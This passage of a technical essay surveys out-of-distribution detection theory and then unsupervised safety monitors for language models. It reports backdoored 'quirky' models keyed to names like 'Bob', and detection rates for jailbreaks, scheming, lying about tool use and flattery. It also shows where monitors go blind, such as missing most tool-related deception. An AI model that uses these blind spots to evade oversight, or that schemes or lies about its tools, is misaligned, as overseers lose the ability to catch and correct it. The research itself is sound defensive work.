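$H$ is entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch described earlier. For a perfect model, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m)$ is zero and the right-hand side becomes

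$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Even a perfect model gives anomalies a higher log-density on average if normal data have more entropy than anomalies and the difference in entropy is larger than the mismatch between the two distributions.

Both sides of the dispute fit into this formula. If the supports are disjoint, the mismatch is infinite, and no difference in entropy can cause a reversal. Slight noise makes the mismatch finite, though it may still be very large. Changing coordinates changes the entropies but not the mismatch, so it can turn a positive result into a negative one.

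Suppose that normal sensor readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a fault reduces it to 0.5, with both centred on zero. With one sensor, scoring by the exact density gives an AUROC of 0.30. With ten independent sensors that all have the fault, the AUROC is 0.02, because faulty readings have a higher average log-density than normal ones and each sensor adds to the difference. In a related result, Kim and colleagues prove that when the entropy difference exceeds the mismatch, the lower bound on the difference in average log-density falls in proportion to the number of dimensions.

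One experiment tested the effect of dimension on images by reducing them to a smaller set of roughly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. Using fewer components made the reversal milder but did not remove it. It also made the density easier to estimate, so the result again fits both explanations.

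By the identity, whether the 2018 failure was the models' fault depends on the size of the true mismatch. If we treat the figures from the two Glow models as the true entropies, CIFAR-10 photographs have about 1.407 bits per dimension more than house numbers, or roughly 4,300 bits per image. If the true mismatch is larger than that, a perfect model would give house numbers a lower log-density on average than photographs, and the reversal came from estimation error. A perfect model would still show the reversal if the mismatch is smaller. The CIFAR-10 model's own mismatch with house numbers was about 1,020 bits, but nobody has measured the true mismatch, and we cannot infer it from a good fit to CIFAR-10 photographs.

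## Is out-of-distribution detection ill-posed unless someone says what to look for?

Nobody knows whether a perfect model of animal and vehicle photographs would detect house numbers, which are one known kind of anomaly. A detector in use also faces anomalies that nobody has described. Zhang and colleagues, who attributed the house-number failure to the models, also proved that no detector can do well against every possible kind of anomaly, even if it has the exact density of normal data.

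Out-of-distribution detection can be treated as a statistical test on a single input $x$, which came either from the nominal distribution $P$ or from some other distribution $Q$. The detector computes a score from $x$, using any available information about $P$, and flags $x$ if the score crosses a threshold. For almost any score, there is a $Q$ different from $P$ for which the detector flags inputs from $Q$ exactly as often as inputs from $P$ at every threshold, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

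### Moving probability between points with the same score

The proof uses the fact that many points usually have the same score. We can move probability among these points without changing the total probability of that score. This changes the distribution of the points but not the distribution of the scores, and the detector uses only the scores.

Suppose a die lands on each of the numbers 1 to 4 with probability 20%, and on 5 and 6 with probability 10% each. Someone swaps it for a die that lands on 1 with probability 80% and on 5 with probability 20%. If the score is the probability of the result under the original die, both dice score 0.2 in 80% of throws and 0.1 in the rest. No threshold on that score can distinguish a throw of one die from a throw of the other.

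For continuous data, Zhang and colleagues use two independent standard normal readings, whose joint density is constant on any circle around the centre. One of their anomalous distributions flips the sign of the second reading whenever the two signs differ. The other replaces both readings with the same positive number, chosen to keep the distance from the centre unchanged. The first change turns (1, −2) into (1, 2), and the second turns it into about (1.58, 1.58). Every point stays on its circle and so keeps the same density. Density scoring and the typicality test therefore do no better than chance, because both scores depend only on the density.

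A different score can easily detect the second fault. If we flag pairs whose readings differ by less than 0.089, the false alarm rate is 5% and we catch every faulty pair. But this detector would miss an equal upward drift in both sensors, because the difference between their readings would have the same distribution as before.

The first fault is hard to detect from a single pair, whatever score is used. Normal pairs have matching signs half the time and faulty pairs always do, so a detector that flags 5% of normal pairs can catch at most 10% of faulty ones, even if it was designed for this fault. The fault is easier to detect over many pairs, because working sensors would produce twenty matching pairs in a row only about once in a million times.

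The proposition requires that some points share a score. A score that gives every point a different value avoids this construction, but it can still do worse than guessing. Its AUROC is 0.25 if anomalies come only from the half of the normal data that it rates as most normal.

The earlier deduction that a rule must flag every interior point or none applies only to rules that give the same verdict in all coordinate systems. Zhang and colleagues' result does not involve changing coordinates, so it also applies to rules with fixed coordinates and to discrete data. It covers density ratios too, because a ratio that is ideal for one background does badly against some other distributions. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that comparing detectors is useful only once researchers agree on which kinds of anomalies matter.

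### When can an algorithm learn to detect anomalies?

In all of these examples, anomalies fall where normal data can also occur. If anomalies and normal data had disjoint supports, a perfect density model would catch every anomaly. But a real detector has only a finite sample of normal data, so we also need to ask what it can learn from that sample.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this with the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC. They start with a set of pairs $(P, Q)$ that might occur and a set of rules from which the algorithm can choose. The algorithm gets samples from $P$ only. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs in use are anomalies, the error of a rule $h$ is

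$$R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\,P(h \text{ flags } x) + \pi\,Q(h \text{ passes } x).$$

(The full version also counts mistakes in sorting normal inputs into classes.) Detection is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error any of the rules can achieve. A single bound on the remaining gap must hold for every pair in the set and shrink to zero as the sample grows.

In ordinary classification, algorithms can meet the corresponding standard without assuming anything about the distributions, as long as the set of rules is not too complex. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for OOD detection, except in trivial cases such as a set with only one rule.

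Part of the reason is that $\pi$, the fraction of readings that are anomalous, cannot be estimated from normal data. Suppose we know both distributions exactly for the sensor that drifts from a mean of 0 to a mean of 3. The rule with the lowest error flags readings above 3.03 if 1% of readings are anomalous, above 1.5 if half are, and above −0.03 if 99% are. The training data are the same in all three cases, so no algorithm can use them to choose the best cutoff in all three. Using 1.5 when only 1% of readings are anomalous gives an error of 6.7%, compared with 0.6% for the best cutoff.

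Fang and colleagues find a similar obstacle for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on $\pi$. Suppose the sensor may drift either up to 3 or down to −3. The best score for upward drift is the reading, with an AUROC of 0.983, and the best score for downward drift is minus the reading. There is no way to tell from normal data which score to use, so detection is not learnable.

"Not learnable" means that no algorithm always gets arbitrarily close to the best score for the anomalies that occur. A detector can fall short of that standard and still be very useful. Density scoring here ranks readings by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.967 in both directions.

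### Disjoint supports are not enough

If normal and anomalous inputs have disjoint supports, a perfect detection rule exists. Fang and colleagues show that this doesn't make detection learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. With a finite number, an algorithm can in principle memorise the normal inputs and flag everything else. If a thermometer records one of 100 whole degrees, then after 10,000 normal readings we expect this method to flag less than 0.4% of new normal readings. The number of possible small colour images is also finite, but it is $2^{24{,}576}$, so the algorithm would flag practically every new photograph because it had never seen it before.

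In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask whether the definition was too strict. They call detection uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every pair in the set. They call it non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good enough rule but may need a different number of samples for different pairs. They also treat $\pi$ as known, which makes detection possible in some cases where the supports overlap.

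Even so, they prove that disjoint supports alone do not guarantee learnability in the weaker sense. Their proof uses cases where the anomaly is a single exact value that normal readings never take. An algorithm that accepts values it hasn't seen may miss the anomaly, while one that flags them may flag nearly all normal readings. When half of all inputs are anomalies, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25%. This disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper that a perfect rule would be learnable if it belonged to a set of rules simple enough for ordinary classification.

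With somewhat stronger assumptions, Garov and Chaudhuri get positive results:

| Assumption | Does one sample size work in every case? | Does enough data work in each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size | Yes |
| Disjoint supports, and a limit on how abruptly one of the two densities changes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size | Yes |
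| Disjoint supports and a convex normal region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and normal data have a density | No | Yes |

If normal examples and anomalies are separated by a gap of known size, the algorithm can draw a ball of that radius around every normal example it has seen and flag everything outside the balls. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the normal region.

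Limiting how abruptly the normal density can change gives density scoring a guarantee of its own. With disjoint supports, the normal density is zero wherever anomalies occur, so the limit forces points with higher density to be farther from any anomaly. For example, if the density can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, a point with a density of 0.2 must be at least 0.1 away from any anomaly. The algorithm can therefore estimate the density and accept only the regions where the estimate is high enough as normal, without knowing what the anomalies look like.

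If the normal region is convex, detection is especially easy with a single measurement, because the algorithm can accept everything between the lowest and highest normal readings it has seen. After 99 readings, we expect it to flag only 2% of new normal readings, and it catches every anomaly. With two measurements, the same approach can flag almost all new normal points. This can happen when nearly all normal points lie on the edge of a disc, because the smallest convex shape containing any finite sample leaves out almost all of the edge.

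These guarantees depend on the choice of coordinates. A minimum gap in decibels doesn't guarantee one in watts, and changing coordinates can make a convex region non-convex. The guarantees may also require far too much data. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values lies between 0 and 1, and every anomaly is more than half the maximum possible distance from all normal images. A simple worst-case argument for the ball method divides the space into $2^{3072}$ cells, about $10^{925}$, and requires the sample to cover the cells that contain most normal images. The method may do much better than this bound because real photographs occupy only a tiny share of the cells, but the guarantee alone is too weak to be useful.

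Fang and colleagues also give an exact condition for when detection can be learned, given a finite list of possible nominal distributions. Roughly, for each nominal distribution, a single rule must come as close as we like to both the lowest possible false alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate for every anomaly distribution that might accompany it. If two possible kinds of anomaly require conflicting rules, more normal data won't help. They conclude that different settings need different algorithms and that we shouldn't expect a universal one.

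### Why resemblance needs a weighting

Many detectors assume more loosely that anomalies do not resemble normal data. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that resemblance also depends on a choice. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after the Hans Christian Andersen story.

Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the predicates, or descriptions, that apply to both. Take two ducklings and a cygnet. If we count predicates that pick out the same birds as one, there are eight, one for each possible group, including the empty group. Two of them apply to both ducklings: "is a duckling" and "is a young bird". But two also apply to the cygnet and the first duckling: "is a young bird" and "is either the cygnet or the first duckling". By this count, the cygnet resembles a duckling as much as the ducklings resemble each other.

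The same holds for any number of objects, $n$. A predicate that applies to two particular objects may or may not apply to each of the other $n-2$, so every pair shares exactly

$$2^{\,n-2}$$

predicates. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates.

The obvious objection is that "is either the cygnet or the first duckling" does not describe a real property. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers several ways of restricting which predicates count and finds that many do not help. Excluding predicates that apply to nothing leaves the number shared by each pair unchanged. If only descriptions that specify every detail count, two different things share no predicates. He argues instead for weighting each property by how natural or important it is.

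Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups his theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and we examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we don't. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the observations alone do not show which word to use to predict the colour of the next one.

The theorem shows that a detector based on resemblance needs some weighting of features, just as density scoring needs a notion of volume. It doesn't show that practical detectors fail, because none of them counts every predicate equally. The choice of weights can be reasonable. A vet and a photo editor might disagree about whether a black cat is more like a black dog or a white cat, and each could be right for their own purpose.

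### Choosing features without seeing the anomalies

The choice of features can greatly affect detection even when the features are all sensible. Suppose one of 100 independent sensors drifts to a mean of 3. Density scoring has an AUROC of about 0.67 on all 100 readings, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the drift, and 0.97 on the drifted sensor alone. But an engineer who watches only that sensor will miss drift in the others.

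Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers. They took four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scored each image by how far its features were from the nearest class average, after adjusting for how the features normally vary. The anomalies came from three collections: photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, close-ups of textures, and photographs of plants and animals.

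To see how much the features could reveal, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both normal and anomalous examples. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder anomalies from normal images. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. Still, the result suggests that the networks had discarded or obscured much of the useful information.

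A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task did not require telling cats from dogs, so training did not favour features that would separate them.

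Irrelevant features were the other part of the problem. Li and colleagues used normal and anomalous images together to find the principal components, the main directions in which the features varied. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the distance score and the oracle.

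Nobody could choose the components this way in practice, because it requires access to the anomalies. The choice also did not carry over to other anomalies. With one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped detect photographs of other objects made it significantly worse at detecting textures, plants and animals. Two methods that try to reduce the effect of irrelevant features using only normal data gave little or no improvement for the transformers.

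The oracle's error falls only slowly as networks get larger. With the largest network tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, the error was still more than 5% on photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes.

### New classes and altered conditions

Even a perfect test of whether an input came from a different distribution might not give users what they want. Researchers distinguish two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the system never learned, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. In a covariate shift, the input belongs to a class the system knows but differs from the training data in other ways, such as a cartoon or a noisy photograph of a cat.

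The classifier cannot label the aeroplane correctly, so it makes sense to flag it. With the cartoon, users may prefer a correct answer to an alarm. Likewise, a hospital that buys a new scanner would usually want its diagnostic system to keep working, unless the new images make its diagnoses unreliable. Inputs that should be flagged and inputs that should be answered may both be impossible under the nominal distribution, so knowing that distribution exactly is not enough to decide which ones to flag.

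Trying to detect one kind of shift can make a system worse at handling the other. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of example anomalies. The method improved detection for most of the collections of new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under altered conditions.

High uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of a new class either. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier may reasonably be uncertain which label applies. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from ones of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

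Fang and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by formally defining an input as out-of-distribution only if its label is not among the known ones. Under that definition, a cartoon cat isn't an anomaly for a classifier of cats and dogs, however unusual it looks.

### Is the task ill-posed?

Out-of-distribution detection is ill-posed if the task is to use normal data alone to detect inputs from any other distribution. The data do not determine which detector is best, and for every detector there are some alternative distributions against which it does no better than chance.

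All learning needs assumptions, but errors in those assumptions are harder to discover in out-of-distribution detection. If an ordinary classifier is built on the wrong assumptions, its developer can see from labelled test data that it performs badly. With only normal data, the developer of a detector can measure its false alarm rate but not the share of anomalies it misses.

But the assumptions often don't need to be very detailed. An engineer may know that a fault will push readings outside their normal range without knowing which fault it will be. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the inputs detectors receive are closer to an average case than to the worst one. Density scoring works well on ordinary data tables, which is consistent with this. For photographs, though, assumptions such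 as a gap between the supports of normal and anomalous data are hard to check, and a gap in pixel values may have little to do with what the pictures show.

A well-posed version of the task would specify:

- which data are normal, including any altered conditions that the detector should pass;
- which anomalies matter, either as a family of distributions or as a stated background;
- the features and coordinates, and any notion of distance or volume that the method uses;
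- whether the detector judges single inputs or batches;
- how to measure success, including the acceptable false alarm rate and whether to optimise for the average anomaly or the worst one.

These points overlap. Someone who specifies a background exactly, for instance, doesn't also need to justify a notion of volume.

For the single sensor, we could specify that working readings are standard normal and that faults shift the mean by at least 3 in either direction without changing the spread. The detector must judge one reading at a time with 5% false alarms, and we want the highest detection rate for the fault that is hardest to detect. The problem then has a definite answer. If shifts of 3 and −3 are equally common, the ratio of anomalous to normal density is proportional to $e^{3x} + e^{-3x}$, which rises with distance from zero, so the best rule flags readings more than 1.96 from zero.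 It catches 85% of readings from the hardest faults, and no rule with the same false alarm rate can catch more in both directions.

This rule is density scoring, now justified by a statement about faults. If we add the jammed sensor to the list of faults, the rule has to change. Flagging every reading within 0.05 of zero uses 4 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms allowed, so in the tails the detector can flag only readings more than 2.57 from zero. It catches every jammed reading but only 67% of those that have drifted by 3.

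## What does this mean for unsupervised safety monitoring?

Developers of AI systems often want to catch unsafe requests or behaviour they have never seen. An unsupervised monitor learns only from normal operation and flags whatever looks different, so its designer has to decide, without unsafe examples, which differences matter.

### From normal examples to an alarm

Building such a monitor involves four decisions:

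1. Collect normal examples. A chatbot developer has to decide whether these include rare languages, unusual topics and harmless questions about dangerous subjects.
2. Choose a representation. The monitor can use the text of a request, the system's answer or the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. With activations, someone must also choose which layers and which positions in the text to record.
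3. Choose a score, such as a density or a distance from the normal examples.
4. Set a threshold, usually from the false alarm rate that the operator can tolerate.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of the normal data, relative to how much normal data vary in that direction. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together, the distance is

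$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

For a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For the two sensors with a correlation of 0.7, the pairs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.2 and 5.2. The second is larger because working sensors rarely disagree so much. If the normal data follow a bell curve, the log-density is a constant minus $d(x)^2/2$, so ranking points by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by density.

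The choice of distance can matter a lot. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The AUROC was 0.73 for ordinary distance from the average safe text and 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance.

Mahalanobis distance also removes one arbitrary choice, the units. Suppose we replace $x$ with $Ax + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes $A\mu + b$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, so the new squared distance is

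$$(x-\mu)^{\top} A^{\top} (A \Sigma A^{\top})^{-1} A (x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

Non-linear maps have no such guarantee. If an engineer records $e^{x}$ instead of the sensor reading $x$, normal values have a mean of about 1.65 and a standard deviation of about 2.16. A reading of 2 is then 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, but a reading of −2 is only 0.7 below it. Since $e^{x}$ is never negative, no reading can be more than 0.76 standard deviations below the mean. When set to allow 5% false alarms, the detector therefore flags only high readings. If the sensor drifts down to −3, the detector misses practically every reading, although it would catch most of them on the original scale.

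Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that a simple non-linear step has a large effect on anomaly detection with image classifiers. They divided each image's list of features by its length, keeping only its direction, and then computed Mahalanobis distances to the class averages. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, this cut the share of anomalies that a classifier called SwinV2-B missed in one collection from 58% to 31%. Across 44 classifiers and five collections, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, though three classifiers did slightly worse.

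The original distances depended heavily on the length of the feature vector. Plain black or single-colour images often produced short vectors and passed as normal. Dividing each vector by its length discards information, so the new features are not equivalent to the old ones. The new features also fit a bell curve better, so the improvement may come partly from better estimation.

### What calibration can guarantee

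Conformal calibration limits the false alarm rate without requiring a good density model. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside $n$ normal examples that they had not used to build the detector. If higher scores are more anomalous, a new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out scores that are at least } s}{n+1}.$$

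Suppose a new input scores higher than all 19 held-out inputs. Its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the new input is normal, each of the 20 inputs is equally likely to score highest, so this happens 5% of the time. If we flag inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05, we therefore falsely flag at most 5% of normal inputs.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any score in any coordinates, whether the score is good or useless. The engineers who recorded $x$ and $e^{-x}$ both had 5% false alarms, but one caught far more of the upward drift than the other. A monitor that scored inputs at random would also have 5% false alarms, and it would catch 5% of dangerous cases.

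The 5% is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. With only 19 examples, about one team in seven would get a monitor whose true false alarm rate was above 10%. With 999, the true rate would usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter guarantee that holds, with a chosen probability, for a team's own held-out set, but it can make the detector less sensitive.

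An accurate overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of normal inputs. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, grouped safe inputs to the language model LLaMA3-8B by their activations and applied a single threshold that gave 5% false alarms overall. Of the 98 groups with at least ten safe inputs, 71 had no false alarms, but the monitor flagged more than half of the inputs in seven others. If one of those seven groups came from people who write in a particular dialect, the monitor could be nearly unusable for them.

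When hazards are rare, most alarms can also be false, even if the monitor flags only a small share of harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of which are dangerous. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless conversations raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all 100 dangerous ones, 99% of its alarms are false. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, can control this rate with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same held-out scores.

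To keep the false discovery rate below 10% in this example, the procedure would need p-values of about 0.00001. P-values that small require about 100,000 held-out conversations, and the monitor would have to score the dangerous conversations above nearly all of them. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives limits on the share of false alarms that hold at every threshold at once. These methods limit how much of reviewers' time the monitor wastes, but they don't guarantee how many dangerous conversations it catches.

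### Tests with planted behaviour

Researchers have to supply anomalies to find out what monitors catch. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" or a similar name and use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob" or a similar name. They trained the monitors on activations from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds.

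No monitor worked for every model and task. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Several monitors separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on arithmetic questions. But on questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, the average AUROCs across monitors for Llama were 0.49 and 0.53, although Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on both.

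An experiment by Johnston and colleagues shows a problem much like the one with density scoring. They trained a normalizing flow on Llama's activations and scored inputs by the flow's own density, which had an average AUROC of 0.58, and by Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, which averaged 0.74. On addition questions, the figures were 0.48 and 0.99. The flow's output therefore preserved information that its density did not capture. But the two scores also relied on different data, since the flow was trained on activations from the original model and the Mahalanobis distance used trusted examples from the retrained one.

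*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on a similar arithmetic task, where every normal prompt, including those in the trusted set, contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". The score therefore doesn't show whether the monitor detected faulty reasoning or an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues had added more names because of this problem, and found that the extra names usually made detection harder. The same method had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 at detecting images altered to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier.

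### Tests with harmful content

Chen and colleagues used more practical hazards: requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. They built monitors from about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models, using activations from the last token of the model's response. Their own methods first ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any input. One then measured the distance to the nearest group of safe examples, using only features that were often active.

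The table shows results for the five larger models, which had at least 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of unsafe cases that each method caught with 5% false alarms.

| Method | Average AUROC | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.89 | 41–64% |
| Distance on frequently active features | 0.90 | 26–68% |
| Learned features for each group | 0.91 | 45–72% |
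| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 91–96% |

These are useful detection rates for monitors trained without unsafe examples, though the classifier's results show how much such examples can help. The choice of representation mattered more than the choice among the best unsupervised methods. For a simpler distance method, switching to the sparse features raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.81.

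Ganguly and colleagues report even better results from a monitor that used three embedding models to compare each new text with its neighbours among about 40,000 safe prompts. One version had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. On one of these, when set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, it flagged 2% of the safe ones, while the best competing system flagged 52%.

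But the safe examples were instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones came from separate collections such as online comments. The monitor may therefore have succeeded partly by detecting the source of a text. It did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, a test of whether a system can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Some classifiers trained on harmful examples did better on these. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem of mismatched sources by including the safe parts of their test collections among the normal examples.

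### Unfamiliar failures and unfamiliar languages

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether an anomaly score helps a safety classifier catch failures it has not seen. They trained the classifier on safe and unsafe conversations but left out seven kinds of failure. They then added a Mahalanobis score based on the classifier's activations for safe conversations. The table gives the share of failures caught at a 1% false alarm rate, using the model Gemma 2 9B.

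| Failure absent from training | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

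The combined monitor did better on all seven, raising the average from 31% to 38%. (Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 44.8%, which include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.) But it still missed over 90% of the cases involving tools or insecure code. Random flagging would catch 1%, so catching 1.8% is barely an improvement.

Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising the tokens in a text are on average. It helped detect flattery, where many of the words were unusual, but not cases where an assistant lied about a tool, because only a few tokens were surprising and averaging over the conversation hid them.

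The main drawback of the monitor with Mahalanobis distance was false alarms on harmless conversations in Swahili. Its threshold allowed 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, but it flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones, while the classifier alone flagged none. The conformal guarantee would not have prevented these false alarms, because it covers only normal inputs from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

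Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the normal data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. But the test collections contained no harmful conversations in Swahili, so we don't know whether the monitor became more likely to miss those.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested two new kinds of harmless text. The AUROC of one of their monitors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the language model. It recovered to at least 0.96 after they adjusted the scores within each group, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. For LLaMA3-8B, that meant labelling at least 600 unsafe examples, since one group alone contained more than 60,000. The labelled examples came from the same collections as the test cases, so the recovery does not show that the monitor would catch a new kind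 of attack.

### Making the choices deliberately

The easiest precaution is to list the hazards the monitor should catch, then choose its representation. A monitor for lies about tool calls might record whether each call succeeded and what the assistant then told the user, instead of averaging over the whole conversation. This takes time, and the monitor may become worse at catching other hazards.

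The representation then needs a justification. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method can learn the shape of the safe data from a limited sample. Whether that shape distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones is a question they treat separately. The answer depends on the unsafe inputs, and Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one kind of anomaly can be poor for detecting another.

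Comparing several monitors helps only if they respond to different things. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of two different scores, both computed from activations, had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Scores based on how activations affected the answer were less closely correlated with these, at 0.60, but simple combinations of the two types did not improve detection. Extra monitors also add false alarms. If any of three monitors can raise an alarm and the total false alarm rate must stay below 5%, limiting each to about 1.7% is safe but makes each one less sensitive.

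Planted anomalies give the most direct evidence of whether a monitor works. If it catches 60 out of 60 independent test cases of one kind, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. They need to hold back some kinds of anomaly until the final test, or they may tune the monitor to the examples they planted. They should also plant harmless novelties, such as a new language, to measure false alarms outside the familiar data. Good test cases take a lot of work to make, and an accidental clue can easily make a test too simple, as the Alice and Bob prompts show.

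### Hazards that nobody has named

The obvious objection to this advice is that people want unsupervised monitors for hazards they can't list, so requiring a full list would defeat the purpose. Attackers invent new jailbreaks, and new models may fail in ways their developers never considered. A classifier trained on past failures can miss these, as the results on unfamiliar failures show.

An unsupervised monitor can still help by flagging unfamiliar situations. Feng and colleagues describe a classifier as checking whether a conversation is safe, and an anomaly detector as checking whether anyone has seen something like it before. In their tests, using both caught more failures, and a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters plus anomaly detection did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger without it. An alarm could trigger a human review or make the system wait before taking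 an irreversible action. These responses are reasonable even if most flagged situations are harmless, as long as there are few enough alarms to handle.

Reviewing alarms also produces labelled examples, which can improve the next version of the monitor. Even unlabelled data from actual use can help, because their distribution can be compared with that of the trusted examples. When Johnston and colleagues used the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted examples, the best average AUROC for Mistral's activations rose from 0.85 to 0.94. But anomalies were common in those data, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) warns that methods that group activations without labels struggle when anomalies are rare.

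The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence, because for almost any score, some anomalies score the same as normal inputs. Even a long period without alarms cannot show whether such anomalies have occurred. Chen and colleagues do not recommend using unsupervised monitors alone. They warn that operators who get too many false alarms may raise the threshold, which would let through more of the dangerous inputs.
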